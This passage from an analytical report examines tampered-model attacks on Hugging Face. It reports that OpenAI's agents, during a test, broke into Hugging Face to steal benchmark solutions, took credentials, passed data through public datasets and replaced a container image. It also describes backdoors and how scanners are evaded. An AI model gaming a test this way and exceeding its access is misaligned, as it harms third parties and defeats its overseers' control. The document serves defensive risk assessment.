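The assurance about the hub's files still rests mainly on Hugging Face's own investigation, because the outside review examined how the agents behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, wrote a 91-page analysis centred on how the agents worked together. METR (2026) reviewed the agents' transcripts on OpenAI's premises. Almost all were dated 7 July or later, and OpenAI later supplied a more complete set because METR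 had noted gaps. Redwood Research says that it took no payment and that the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope.

Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was the agents' attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions, and altering a popular model would not have helped with that. An intruder who wanted to spread a poisoned model might have used the same access very differently and tried harder to hide it, so the case is a limited guide to that kind of attack.

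### Files the agents did add or change

The agents wrote data to the hub, although nobody has reported that they altered a model. They published their own datasets to attack the machines that processed them, and used public datasets to pass commands and results back and forth. According to OpenAI, they also repurposed a public dataset repository to hold private data, uploading a stolen benchmark archive in five encrypted parts.

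Outside researchers believe that the agents also used a stolen staff token to add files to a public dataset repository of an official Hugging Face account (*Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*). If so, this seems to conflict with the notice's "no evidence of tampering" with public datasets. Hugging Face may not have found the files by 16 July, or it may have meant that nobody had changed existing content. The later statement about customer-facing datasets would still be true, since this repository is the company's own. The researchers found keys and other sensitive data still publicly available after the company's first clean-up and worked with Hugging Face to get them removed.

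The clearest substitution happened at OpenAI, where the company's agents replaced a container image in its internal package store. A program requesting the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed the replacement and found no evidence that any other program had fetched or run it. The image wasn't a model and the store wasn't a public hub, but an intruder did put a different file under a trusted name, which the reports on Hugging Face describe only as a possibility.

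### How a replacement would show

Three kinds of record could reveal that someone had replaced a model: the commit history, hashes of the files, and signatures.

Each upload to a repository adds a commit that records the time, the account and the files changed. New weights in a model that its publisher finished two years ago would look odd to anyone who read the commit history, but few people read it, and commits made with a stolen token appear under the owner's name. Git also lets someone with enough control over a repository rewrite its commit history, and an intruder inside the hub might be able to change what the site displays.

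If one number in the weights changes, the file's hash, or checksum, changes too, and so does the commit hash that depends on it. A user who recorded the old hash can therefore detect the replacement, as long as the attacker can't alter that record. A hash on the model's own page is little use, because whoever replaces the file can usually change the page too. The user's software also has to compute the hash of the file it received. If it relies on the hub to send the right file for a given hash, an intruder in the hub's systems could send a different one.

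Changes to popular models are easier to prove after the fact because many companies and individuals keep old copies. Ant Group had a mirror of nearly the whole hub in 2024, and Microsoft now stores its own copies of the models it offers. Anyone with an old copy could show that a file had changed, but they would have to check, and the publisher may have had an honest reason to correct the weights.

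To sign a model, the publisher uses a private key to compute a code from the files. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files match what the publisher signed. The private key doesn't have to be on the hub, so someone who steals an access token or breaks into the hub's systems can't produce a valid signature.

| Who replaces the file | Commit history | Hash noted beforehand | Publisher's signature |
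|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a stolen token | Shows an upload under the owner's name | No longer matches | Missing or invalid |
| Someone who gets a false conversion accepted | Shows the bot's proposal | None exists for the new file | Missing, unless the owner signs the new file |
| An intruder in the hub's systems | May show nothing | No longer matches, if the user recomputes it | Missing or invalid |

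Nobody seems to have published a count of the signed models on Hugging Face, and the company's notice of July 2026 doesn't mention signatures among its reasons for thinking that the public models were intact. Their share is probably small, because the usual line of code that loads a model doesn't check for a signature, so signing protects only the few users who check by hand.

Those users also need to know which key belongs to the publisher. If they get the key from the model's page, an attacker who controls the page can replace both the model and the key, and the signature will appear valid.

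## How the cases compare with a compromised-model scenario

In the rehearsed scenario, many organisations have already built a model into their products when someone discovers that it is compromised. No documented case reached that stage, but several include parts of the scenario.

In August 2023 a security researcher known as threlfall_hax opened Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. The accounts looked so genuine that employees asked to join them, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE regularly updates. The researcher then had full access to any models the employees uploaded and could have replaced those models.

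In the table, "reach claimed" is the largest published figure for a case, and "harm confirmed" covers only publicly documented damage.

| Case | Who acted | What they uploaded or altered | How users came to it | Time online | Reach claimed | Harm confirmed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Mithril Security | One fact in a model's weights | Account name one letter off the real one | Not published | Over 40 downloads | None | Demonstration |
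| Fake organisation accounts, 2023 | threlfall_hax | A model with malware inside | Employees asked to join | Not published | No figure | None | Demonstration |
| goober2 and the star23 models, 2023–24 | Unknown | Pickle files with a reverse shell | No lure, and some pages warned people off | Two months or more for star23 | No figure | None | Unattributed live payload |
| nullifAI, found in 2025 | Unknown | Reverse shell in an unusual archive | No lure | Over eight months, by one estimate | No figure | None | Unattributed live payload |
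| Reused model names, 2025 | Unit 42 | Models with a reverse shell | Old addresses in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues | Not published | Thousands of projects that name reclaimable addresses | None | Demonstration |
| Qwen2 imitation, March 2026 | Unknown | Reverse shell and no weights | A well-known model's name | A few days | 108 downloads | None | Unattributed live payload |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Unknown | Script that installed an infostealer | Copied OpenAI page and fake likes | Under a day | About 244,000 downloads, mostly fake | None | Hostile campaign |
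| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents, during a test | No model, as far as anyone has reported | Users played no part | 9 to 13 July | Several internal systems | Theft of private data and credentials | Fits none of the three |
| Altered chat templates, November 2026 | Unknown | Templates, and in two cases a hidden program | Working models first, the trap later | About three days with the trap | 2,807 downloads, many from before the trap | None | Hostile campaign |

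The table omits the access tokens exposed in 2023, the flaw in the safetensors conversion service and the 2024 Spaces break-in, because no report shows that anyone used them to alter a model. It also omits the Android and Roblox campaigns, whose operators used the hub for storage or advertising.

### What the cases share and where they differ

Only the July 2026 break-in caused confirmed harm, and it harmed Hugging Face and some of its account holders, not people who downloaded a model. Nobody has publicly named a person or organisation that lost anything in the other cases. As with the fake Privacy Filter, victims may not have noticed their losses or linked them to the model.

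In both hostile campaigns, the attackers wanted access to the user's computer. The altered templates of November 2026 changed what a model wrote, but only to get a program running. The rehearsed scenario usually involves a model made to give wrong answers to the people relying on it, and no hostile upload on record tried to do that.

Nobody has identified the makers of the five uploads that were not demonstrations. There is little evidence that a state-backed attacker was involved, since the link between the fake Privacy Filter and the group Silver Fox is unconfirmed. MITRE does connect one state-backed group with Hugging Face, but as a user of the service. In 2025, the Russian group APT28 sent Ukrainian targets malware that called the model Qwen 2.5 Coder through Hugging Face and ran the commands the model wrote. MITRE reports no tampering with the model.

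The unattributed uploads and the hostile campaigns differ most in how long they lasted and how many visitors they drew. The star23 models and nullifAI stayed online for months under names that nobody would search for, while the fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list and was gone within a day. Duration and popularity are probably connected, because a page that attracts victims also attracts security companies, while a model with an obscure name like baller12 attracts hardly anyone. An attacker would need a way around this to reach many users for a long time.

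The table contains only cases that somebody caught, so it would omit an attacker who attracted a few hundred real users without getting onto any list.

The attackers also differed in where they put their effort. Whoever made nullifAI got a file past the hub's scanner but made no attempt to find victims. The fake Privacy Filter's makers built a convincing page but put their malware in an ordinary script that a careful reader could have recognised. The attackers of November 2026 came closest to doing both, since they hid the attack where few people look and waited until users had begun to trust the models.

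### How MITRE labels the same cases

A threat catalogue is a useful check on any list of scenario elements because the people who compiled it had no stake in this scenario. ATLAS lists techniques an attacker might use and gives each a maturity label. Roughly, "Feasible" means that research suggests a technique would work, "Demonstrated" that researchers have carried it out on a realistic system, and "Realized" that real attackers have used it. ATLAS recently added a filter for these labels, according to Cunningham (2026), a programme manager at MITRE.

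ATLAS also sorts its case studies into exercises and incidents. PoisonGPT is an exercise, meaning that researchers carried out the attack themselves.

Five case studies in the July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS deal with tampered models on public hubs. Four are classed as exercises: PoisonGPT, the fake organisation accounts, Unit 42's reused names, and a 2025 demonstration of poisoned chat templates. The fifth, nullifAI, is classed as an incident, with the actor listed as unknown. The classification is defensible, since no researcher has claimed the files, but it puts two uploads that may have been an experiment in the same class as a fraud that took at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits from the state of California. The release omits the fake Privacy Filter, which HiddenLayer had reported almost three months earlier. Anyone using ATLAS to count real attacks through model hubs would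 therefore find only nullifAI, which may not be one.

The maturity labels also need careful reading. "Manipulate AI Model" is labelled Realized, but that does not show that attackers have been altering models' behaviour. Of the narrower techniques it covers, only "Embed Malware", which means hiding code in a model file, is Realized. "Poison AI Model", which means changing the weights, is Demonstrated, and so is changing the model's architecture. "AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model" is also Realized, but its description covers both ordinary malware and altered models.

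ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it cannot be used to assess the scenario's assumptions about scale, such as how many sectors use the model. The grades below are based on the documented cases and use four marks: seen in a hostile campaign, seen in an unattributed upload, only demonstrated, and not found.

| Scenario element | Grade | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful upload gets through | Seen in a hostile campaign | Fake Privacy Filter |
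| It runs code on the user's machine | Seen in a hostile campaign, through a script; seen in unattributed uploads, through loading the model | Fake Privacy Filter; star23 models |
| Scanners miss it | Seen in a hostile campaign | Altered chat templates of November 2026 |
| It arrives through a cloud catalogue | Only demonstrated | Unit 42's tests on Vertex AI and Azure |
| It has many real users | Not found | Fake Privacy Filter, whose downloads were mostly fake |
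| A popular model is replaced under its own name | Only demonstrated, with abandoned names | Legit Security's takeover of sberbank-ai |
| Its weights carry a dormant backdoor | Only demonstrated | BadSeek |
| Copies and fine-tuned versions inherit the fault | Only demonstrated, in the laboratory | Research on poisoned pre-trained models |
| Many sectors fail at once | Not found | None |

The scenario needs all nine at once, and no recorded case has more than three or four of them. The hostile campaigns have the first three. Unit 42's test adds the cloud catalogue and the reused name, but the researchers were the attackers, and no outside user is known to have loaded their models.

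### The elements with real attacks behind them

The first element is beyond dispute, since anyone can upload a model to a public hub and people have uploaded malicious ones. The second needs a qualification, because no published report documents a payload running on a victim's machine. The payloads did work when researchers ran them, and the fake Privacy Filter's infostealer sent out data from HiddenLayer's test machine.

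The distinction between a script and a weights file also matters for planning. An organisation can stop an attack that needs a user to run a script by forbidding staff to run scripts from model pages, but an attack that only needs the model to be loaded can start on a server with nobody present. Attackers have so far used the script method in an open campaign, while the loading method has appeared only in uploads of unknown purpose.

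The altered templates are the best evidence for the third element. Researchers already knew that the hub's scanners missed this method. The Android campaign also got its files past the hub's antivirus check, but those files were ordinary Android programs, so they are better evidence about the antivirus program than about model scanners.

The template case also shows how quickly a grade can change. MITRE added "Modify Prompt Construction Logic", its name for altering a template, on 31 July 2026 and labelled it Demonstrated. Attackers were using the method on Hugging Face by late November. A Demonstrated label therefore describes the record on one date and gives little assurance about the following year, particularly when the method only requires editing a few lines of text.

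### The elements that only researchers have shown

Unit 42 and Legit Security ran all their takeover tests on names that the original owners had abandoned. Nobody has publicly replaced a popular model whose publisher was still active, even as a demonstration, although Lasso Security held tokens that would have allowed it.

The fake organisation accounts suggest a different route. Employees took the account for their employer's own, so the researcher didn't need to steal a name or wait for somebody to abandon one. This would better suit an attacker interested in one company than someone who wanted to cause a widespread emergency. It could also deliver altered weights. PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a copy of the ATLAS record with its individual steps, notes that the researcher used the editing tool EasyEdit to put false facts into Meta's Llama-2-7b, much as Mithril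 had done with GPT-J a few weeks earlier.

Private copies protect an organisation if a name on the hub changes hands, but they can have the same weakness. According to MITRE, the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private registries of container images exposed on the internet by mistake. Outsiders could write to about 70% of them, and the images contained more than 1,000 different AI models. Anyone who found a writable registry could have replaced a model there without touching the hub. Trend Micro describes what an attacker could do, and MITRE classes the study as an exercise.

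The dormant backdoor is the most researched element of the compromised-model scenario, but it has the least evidence of use. The few small searches of public models have found only one candidate, a toxic-comment filter, and it is doubtful.

Whether copies of a model inherit a fault depends on the kind of fault. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, interviewed 12 people who had published between 4 and 2,500 models each. Most of them fine-tuned models from a hub, meaning they trained them further on their own data. Someone who fine-tunes a model from a malicious pickle file will trigger the payload but normally won't pass it on, because saving the result writes a new file from the weights in memory. A malicious chat template is more likely to survive, since people usually copy the template along with the model.

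The compromised-model scenario involves altered weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it might damage a backdoor, but an attacker can plan for this. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted weaknesses in a pre-trained model that opened a backdoor after someone else fine-tuned it. It is therefore plausible that fine-tuned models inherit such weaknesses, but nobody has traced one from a public model into its descendants. The hub would be a good place to look, because many model pages name the model they came from.

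### How many people a compromised model would reach

The two elements marked "not found" both concern scale and depend on how people choose models. By theCUBE Research's count, about 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face, and their average download count is roughly 8,000 times that of the other repositories.

This pattern predates the hub's recent growth. When Hugging Face had only about 63,000 models, Jiang and colleagues compared its download rates with those of npm and PyPI, the main JavaScript and Python package registries. They found that many Hugging Face models had high download rates, but that the rates dropped rapidly further down the list. Their interviews suggest one reason is that people commonly chose models from leading companies such as Google and Meta, because they trusted the data and found the models easy to adapt.

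Downloads are concentrated on a few models, so most new uploads stay obscure. But an attacker who took over one of the most popular names would reach a large number of systems, many of them automatic. This concentration also means defenders could protect most users by guarding a small part of the hub.

Most downloads are of small models, which mostly sort text, search documents or recognise images, and these may not be the models planners have in mind. A fault in one would show up as bad search results or a filter that lets the wrong things through. That could do serious damage, for instance in a system that screens messages for fraud, and an organisation might take weeks to trace the errors to a model it had downloaded years ago.

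There is no public count of which sectors use which models. A download record may contain an internet address, but it doesn't show whether the machine belongs to a hospital, a bank or a student. It is reasonable to assume that each of the few most popular models runs in many sectors, but that assumption is untested for the rest of the 44,000.

MITRE records one case where a researcher measured how many people ran a malicious upload. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned skill on the registry for the AI agent now called OpenClaw. The skill made the agent contact his server, so he could count users instead of download requests. In the first eight hours, 16 different users downloaded and ran it, and he described it as the registry's most downloaded skill. Model hubs have more visitors, so the number doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to doubt that download figures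 in the hundreds of thousands represent that many users.

### What the lack of reports can tell us

Four of the nine elements are supported only by demonstrations, and two have no supporting evidence. The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that attackers aren't doing these things if people have checked many models and checked them well.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the models on a hub are bad. An inspector picks $n$ models at random and runs a check that catches a bad model with probability $d$. Each model checked then has a chance $pd$ of turning out to be a bad one that the inspector catches, so the chance of finding none at all is

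$$(1 - pd)^n \approx e^{-npd}$$

If the inspector finds nothing, the largest value of $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, that happens when $npd$ is about 3, which gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If a scan of 10,000 models finds nothing and the check catches half of the bad ones, the bound is 0.06%, or 1,500 bad models on a hub of 2.5 million. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has run such a scan for altered weights. The bound isn't an estimate of how many bad models there are, since a clean result is just as compatible with zero as with a few hundred. It means only that more than 1,500 would be surprising.

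The result depends heavily on the quality of the check:

| Chance of catching a bad model | Upper bound after 10,000 clean results | On a hub of 2.5 million models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.033% | about 830 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 15,000 |

The formula gives a useful answer for payloads that run code. ModelShield found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope. In a separate check it caught five of eight malicious models, so the detection rate $d$ is about 0.6. The upper bound on the rate of malicious models on ModelScope is then about 0.016%, or 1 in 6,250, which is well below the rate the tool found on Hugging Face. The ModelScope result is therefore informative, at least for the kinds of payload the tool recognises, although eight models is a small sample for estimating $d$.

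The same calculation barely limits the possible rate of weight-level backdoors. Zeng and colleagues checked 49 language models. If we treat their one unexplained filter as innocent and assume their method never misses a backdoor, the upper bound on the share of backdoored models is still about 6%. If the method misses half of them, the bound rises to 12%. If the filter was backdoored, the bound under a perfect method is between 9% and 10%. A rate of one in ten across the hub is implausible because planting a backdoor takes effort for little obvious reward, but the searches can't exclude it.

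Nobody outside the hub has published a systematic check for takeovers of abandoned names, so $n$ is zero and there is no bound.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks models at random and that $d$ stays the same whatever the attacker does. Both assumptions favour the inspector. Zeng and colleagues sensibly looked only at models with more than 100 downloads a month, so their sample was not random. A detection rate measured on backdoors that researchers planted is weak evidence of the rate against an attacker who has read their paper, as Khilar's experiment showed.

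Random sampling is probably the wrong method because downloads are so lopsided. A bound of 0.06% still allows about 26 bad models among the 44,000 that matter, and one would be enough for the scenario. It would be better to check all 44,000. Even then, if the check catches only half of bad models and finds none, there could still be as many as four at 95% confidence, since it would miss all four about 6% of the time and all five only about 3% of the time. To be 95% sure that there isn't even one, the check would have to catch 95% of bad models.

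The absence of reported harm is better evidence than the absence of reported tampering. If a popular model had failed in many sectors at once, hospitals, banks and newspapers would have noticed, and security companies would have competed to explain it, so we can be fairly confident that this hasn't happened. But a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase would cause no such failures until somebody used the phrase, so the record is only weak evidence against a backdoor that is already in place.

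### What software packages add

Because few cases involving models are documented, planners tend to draw on attacks on software packages from registries like npm and PyPI. Attackers have repeatedly compromised trusted packages. In December 2024, attackers got a cryptocurrency miner into official releases of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition package. ATLAS refers to a case from the last week of 2022, when somebody published malicious software under the name of a package that PyTorch's test builds depended on.

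The most instructive case for the question of replaced models is Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. According to MITRE, a GitHub user called lkmanka58 used an overly permissive access token on 13 July 2025 to add malicious code to the assistant's VS Code extension. Amazon's official release of 17 July included the code, which started an AI agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn the release by 25 July. According to Amazon, nobody lost anything because a syntax error kept the code from running.

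An outsider got a harmful change into Amazon Q, a trusted product, under its own name, and it stayed available for about a week. On model hubs, attacks very close to this have only been demonstrated. The weakness was also familiar, since Lasso Security had found hundreds of Hugging Face tokens with write access in public code. A model would be easier to replace in one respect, because an upload to its main branch is live at once for everyone who hasn't pinned a version. The change to Amazon Q sat for four days before the release in a public code repository, where somebody could have spotted it.

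In the second case, someone registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, imitating the email company Postmark, and published a working tool that lets AI agents send email. After the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, its owner released a version that secretly copied every message to an address the owner controlled. MITRE says the attacker obtained users' emails but gives no number of victims. The attackers of November 2026 used the same plan with their chat templates, and the package case makes it more plausible that the plan can succeed on a hub.

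Jiang and colleagues found that people reuse models in much the same way as packages, which supports comparing the two, but an attacker gains different things from each. A package normally runs code on the victim's machine, so an attacker who controls one can steal passwords within minutes. An attacker who controls a model stored as safetensors can only change its answers, and turning wrong answers into money or intelligence takes planning and knowledge of who uses the model. The attacker could add a pickle file or a script to run code on the victim's machine, but recent loading software may refuse the pickle file and ignore the script.

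This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two records. A criminal who finds a token for a popular package has an obvious use for it, while one who finds a token for a popular model might well prefer to keep looking. If so, the package cases are good evidence that attackers can take over a trusted name, but poor evidence of how often this will happen to models. They are no evidence for dormant backdoors, since package attackers have little need to wait for a secret phrase. The argument is weaker for attackers who want to influence decisions rather than steal passwords, since they might accept the extra work.

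A changed model is also harder to inspect than a changed package, because an investigator can read new code but not new weights. A replaced model might therefore go unexplained for longer than the week or so that Amazon needed, even if somebody noticed the new upload on the first day.

Compromising a package would also be a more direct way for an attacker to make many sectors fail at once, because thousands of different models are loaded through the same few libraries. An attack through a model would do this only if all those sectors used the same model, but a great many of them already use the same loading software.
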